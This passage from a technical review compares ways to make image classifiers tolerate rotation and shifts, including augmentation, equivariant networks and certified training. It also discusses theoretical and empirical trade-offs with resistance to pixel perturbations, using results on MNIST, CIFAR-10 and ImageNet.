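Another experiment suggests that training for rotation tolerance doesn't have to reduce clean accuracy. Rowe, Thérien and colleagues (2022), in *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations*, trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with a loss for the upright image plus a penalty for changing the prediction on a harmful rotated and shifted copy. Clean accuracy rose from 93.68% to 95.46%. When Yang and colleagues used essentially the same loss, clean accuracy fell from 92.11% to 90.83%. The two groups used different networks and training settings, and when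 changes in accuracy are this small, such differences evidently matter as much as rotation tolerance.

### Building tolerance into the network

Rotation-equivariant networks had the highest clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 in the comparison by Yang and colleagues. With augmentation, the equivariant network matched the accuracy of worst-of-ten training under grid search and was 1.3 points more accurate on clean images. It had 44 layers, compared with 32 in the ordinary network, which may explain some of the difference. The design helped little without rotated training images, when accuracy under grid search was only 16.85%. This network is built for quarter turns and mirror images, so it has no guarantee at the angles in between.

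Dumont and colleagues compared equivariant and ordinary networks with about the same number of parameters, using rotations of up to 10 degrees. The last two columns show how often a rotation changed a correct label.

| Dataset | Clean error, ordinary | Clean error, equivariant | Rotation errors, ordinary | Rotation errors, equivariant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.68% | 0.55% | 1.2% | 0.9% |
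| CIFAR-10 | 8.9% | 6.1% | 77.9% | 52.1% |
| ImageNet | 30.6% | 28.9% | 6.5% | 5.4% |

The equivariant networks did better on both measures on all three datasets, so tolerating rotation did not reduce clean accuracy here. On MNIST, however, H-Net, another type of equivariant network built for rotations of any angle, had about the same clean error as the ordinary network but four times as many rotation errors.

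The rotation errors on CIFAR-10 look far too high. Engstrom and colleagues' ordinary classifier still labelled three-quarters of images correctly after random rotations of up to 30 degrees, a range three times as wide. The way the images were prepared may have made the rotations more damaging. The equivariant network's advantage may be real even if the error rates are inflated.

### Training for provable tolerance

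Certified training makes a network's tolerance easier to prove by including the verifier's worst case in the training loss. In *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*, each training step works as follows:

1. Draw a random angle θ from the range, and take a narrow interval of angles around it.
2. Use the verifier to find the lowest possible score for the correct label and the highest possible score for every other label in that interval.
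3. Minimise κ times the ordinary loss at θ plus (1 − κ) times the loss for those worst-case scores.

A higher κ favours ordinary accuracy over provable tolerance of rotation. Proven accuracy is the share of images that the verifier can prove the classifier labels correctly at every angle in the range. Accuracy at the most harmful angle is at least as high as proven accuracy.

| Dataset and rotation | Training | Clean accuracy | Proven accuracy |
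|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, up to 30° | PGD and augmentation | 99.1% | 86.0% |
| MNIST, up to 30° | Certified | 99.1% | 94.2% |
| CIFAR-10, up to 10° | PGD and augmentation | 71.2% | 65.0% |
| CIFAR-10, up to 10° | Certified | 80.5% | 63.2% |

DeepG checked the networks trained with PGD and augmentation on only 100 images each. On the same 100 CIFAR-10 images, the certified network also reached 65%.

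Certified training did not lower clean accuracy on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 it gave higher clean accuracy than the alternative, but the alternative also trains against pixel perturbations, which lowers clean accuracy by itself. Ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers in the other experiments reach about 92%, 12 points more than the certified network. This gap is a rough estimate of how much certification lowers clean accuracy, although some of it comes from the certified network's simpler design.

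On Tiny ImageNet, the two networks with proven accuracies of 13.1% and 17.4% for rotations of up to 5 degrees had clean accuracies of only 26.0% and 32.2%.

The driving network is a partial exception, because its average steering error on unrotated images fell from 6.07 degrees with ordinary training to 5.36 degrees with certified training. But dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, lowered the error further, to 4.85 degrees. The improvement therefore seems to come from reduced overfitting, which dropout achieves with less computation. Only certified training gave a useful guarantee, with an average worst-case error of 8.05 degrees, compared with more than 96 degrees for the other two methods.

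### Does rotation tolerance weaken resistance to perturbations?

A classifier that is exactly invariant to rotation is equally vulnerable to perturbations at every angle, but this doesn't show whether it is more vulnerable than a classifier that fails on rotated images. Several theoretical results suggest that robustness to rotation conflicts with robustness to perturbations, though they rely on very simple artificial data.

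In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) consider images with one strong feature that predicts the label well and many weak features that are each slightly correlated with it. A small ℓ∞ perturbation can reverse all the weak features but barely affects the strong one. A spatial attack can't change the weak features as a group, but it can move the strong one to any of N positions, where the classifier may not detect it. A classifier is therefore vulnerable to spatial attacks if it relies on the strong feature and to ℓ∞ perturbations if it relies on the weak ones.

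Tramèr and Boneh prove that the average error over the two attacks is at least 1/2 − O(1/√N), where 1/2 is the error of a classifier that always gives the same label. With shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction, N is 49, so the O(1/√N) term may make the bound much weaker than 1/2. They point out that the data assumed in the proof are much simpler than real images.

Kamath and colleagues consider random rotations instead of the most harmful one. In their 2020 example, a central feature matches the label with probability p, and 2d weak features surround it. In one class, half the weak features average 3/√d and the other half average −3/√d, all with a standard deviation of 1. The signs of these averages are reversed in the other class. Adding up one half of the weak features identifies the label more than 99% of the time. A perturbation of size 6/√d makes the weak features of one class look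 like those of the other. A half turn has the same effect because it swaps the two halves.

They prove that accuracy after a random rotation (0 or 180 degrees with equal probability) and accuracy under perturbation can't both exceed p. But this example doesn't really show a trade-off. After the random rotation, the weak features are equally likely to have either class's pattern, whatever the label, so only the central feature contains information about the label. Accuracy under rotation therefore can't exceed p even if the classifier has no resistance to perturbations.

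The later version, in *Can we have it all?* (Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues, 2021), is more convincing. It arranges the weak features so that rotated images still contain information about the label. For any single rotation, some classifier reaches at least 97% accuracy, but the best classifier for upright images may reach no more than 85% on rotated ones. According to the *Supplementary Material*, the proof allows perturbations of up to 4/√d for large d. For d = 10,000, that is 0.04, or 4% of a feature's standard deviation.

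Their limit on the two accuracies is

accuracy under rotation ≤ (1 − accuracy under perturbation) · p / (1 − p)

If p is 0.9, a classifier with 95% accuracy under perturbation can have at most 45% accuracy under rotation. If its accuracy under perturbation is 90%, the limit under rotation rises to 90%, and at 89% it rises to 99%. A classifier that uses only the central feature is 90% accurate under both. If p is 0.6, that classifier is only 60% accurate under both. The severity of the conflict therefore depends on how much information about the label survives both rotation and perturbation, which the theorem doesn't establish for photographs.

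### What happens as the rotation range grows

Kamath and colleagues trained networks on progressively wider ranges of random rotation and measured how often PGD changed the predicted label of upright images. Wider training ranges made predictions more consistent under rotation but less resistant to PGD. On MNIST, the resistance of a network trained on rotations of up to 180 degrees fell by more than half at a perturbation budget of 0.1, whereas a network trained on rotations of up to 60 degrees kept more than 80% accuracy at 0.3. Ordinary and equivariant networks showed the same pattern, which was weaker on CIFAR-10.

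The direction of the change is more believable than the levels. Tramèr and Boneh trained an MNIST network on rotations of up to 30 degrees and small shifts, and it had zero accuracy under perturbations with a budget of 0.3. They used a stronger set of attacks, with up to 100 steps and 40 restarts. Kamath and colleagues also normalised their images, which may put their budgets on a different scale. Rotating MNIST digits through the full circle also makes a 6 and a 9 hard to tell apart, but those digits make up only about a fifth of the images, so they can't account for the whole drop.

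Conversely, when Kamath and colleagues trained networks against larger perturbations, the networks' predictions changed more often under random rotation. Engstrom and colleagues' figures suggest that this effect can be small. Training against perturbations lowered their CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy at random angles from 75.36% to 62.85%, but clean accuracy also fell, from 92.62% to 80.21%. Accuracy at random angles therefore fell from 81% to 78% of clean accuracy.

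On MNIST, the same training barely changed accuracy at the most harmful angle (72.03%, compared with 70.98%) but reduced accuracy at the most harmful shift from 89.80% to 34.13%. Results that combine rotations and shifts can therefore exaggerate a conflict with rotation.

### Training for both

A CIFAR-10 classifier with ordinary training already has almost no accuracy under a strong perturbation attack, so rotation training can't make it much worse. A better test starts with a classifier that resists perturbations and asks what it loses when it also learns to tolerate rotation. Rowe and colleagues provide this comparison, using TRADES for everything except ordinary training:

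| Trained against | Clean accuracy | Under rotation and shift | Under PGD | Under both combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93.68% | 25.94% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Rotations and shifts | 94.91% | 81.98% | 0.01% | 0.00% |
| Perturbations | 84.92% | 18.51% | 56.63% | 4.49% |
| The more harmful of the two | 84.72% | 77.39% | 54.77% | 20.43% |
| Each alone and both combined, at random | 83.65% | 76.01% | 54.00% | 40.24% |

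Adding rotations and shifts to perturbation training raised accuracy under those transformations by 59 points. It lowered accuracy under PGD by about 2 points and clean accuracy by 0.2 points. Almost all the loss of clean accuracy in these classifiers comes from training them to resist perturbations rather than to tolerate rotation.

Tramèr and Boneh found a somewhat larger drop in accuracy. On CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, a network trained only against perturbations had 71.0% accuracy under them. A network also trained against rotation had 65.7% accuracy when the attacker could choose the more harmful of the two for each image. On MNIST, networks trained against one type of attack reached 91.4% under perturbation and 94.6% under rotation and shift, while a network trained against both reached 83.8% when the attacker had that choice. This joint network's clean accuracy was 98.9%,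 compared with 99.4% for ordinary training.

Kamath and colleagues found that training a network for spatial robustness (to changes such as rotation) and adversarial robustness one after the other doesn't work well, because the network loses the first kind while learning the second. They had more success adversarially perturbing randomly transformed images and gradually making both the perturbations and the transformations larger. This consistently gave a better balance between the two kinds of robustness on several datasets.

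A classifier that withstands either attack alone may still fail when an attacker combines them. Engstrom and colleagues found that the damage from rotations, shifts and perturbations roughly adds up. Tramèr and Boneh tested attacks that split a single budget between the two, for example by using half the maximum rotation and shift with half the maximum perturbation. Accuracy fell from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST and from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10.

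Rowe and colleagues allow both perturbations at full strength. In a simple model like the one Tramèr and Boneh use, they prove that no linear classifier can then do better than chance, even though one can reach over 99% clean accuracy. This result does not apply to deep networks, and the best one in their table, which was trained on combined attacks, kept 40.24% accuracy under attack. Training against the more harmful of the two attacks left only 20.43%.

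These combined attacks compute the perturbation δ after rotating the image, so accuracy could be higher against an attacker who has to choose δ before the image is rotated. The comparisons of joint training use small images, and the loss of clean accuracy may be different for large pretrained models.
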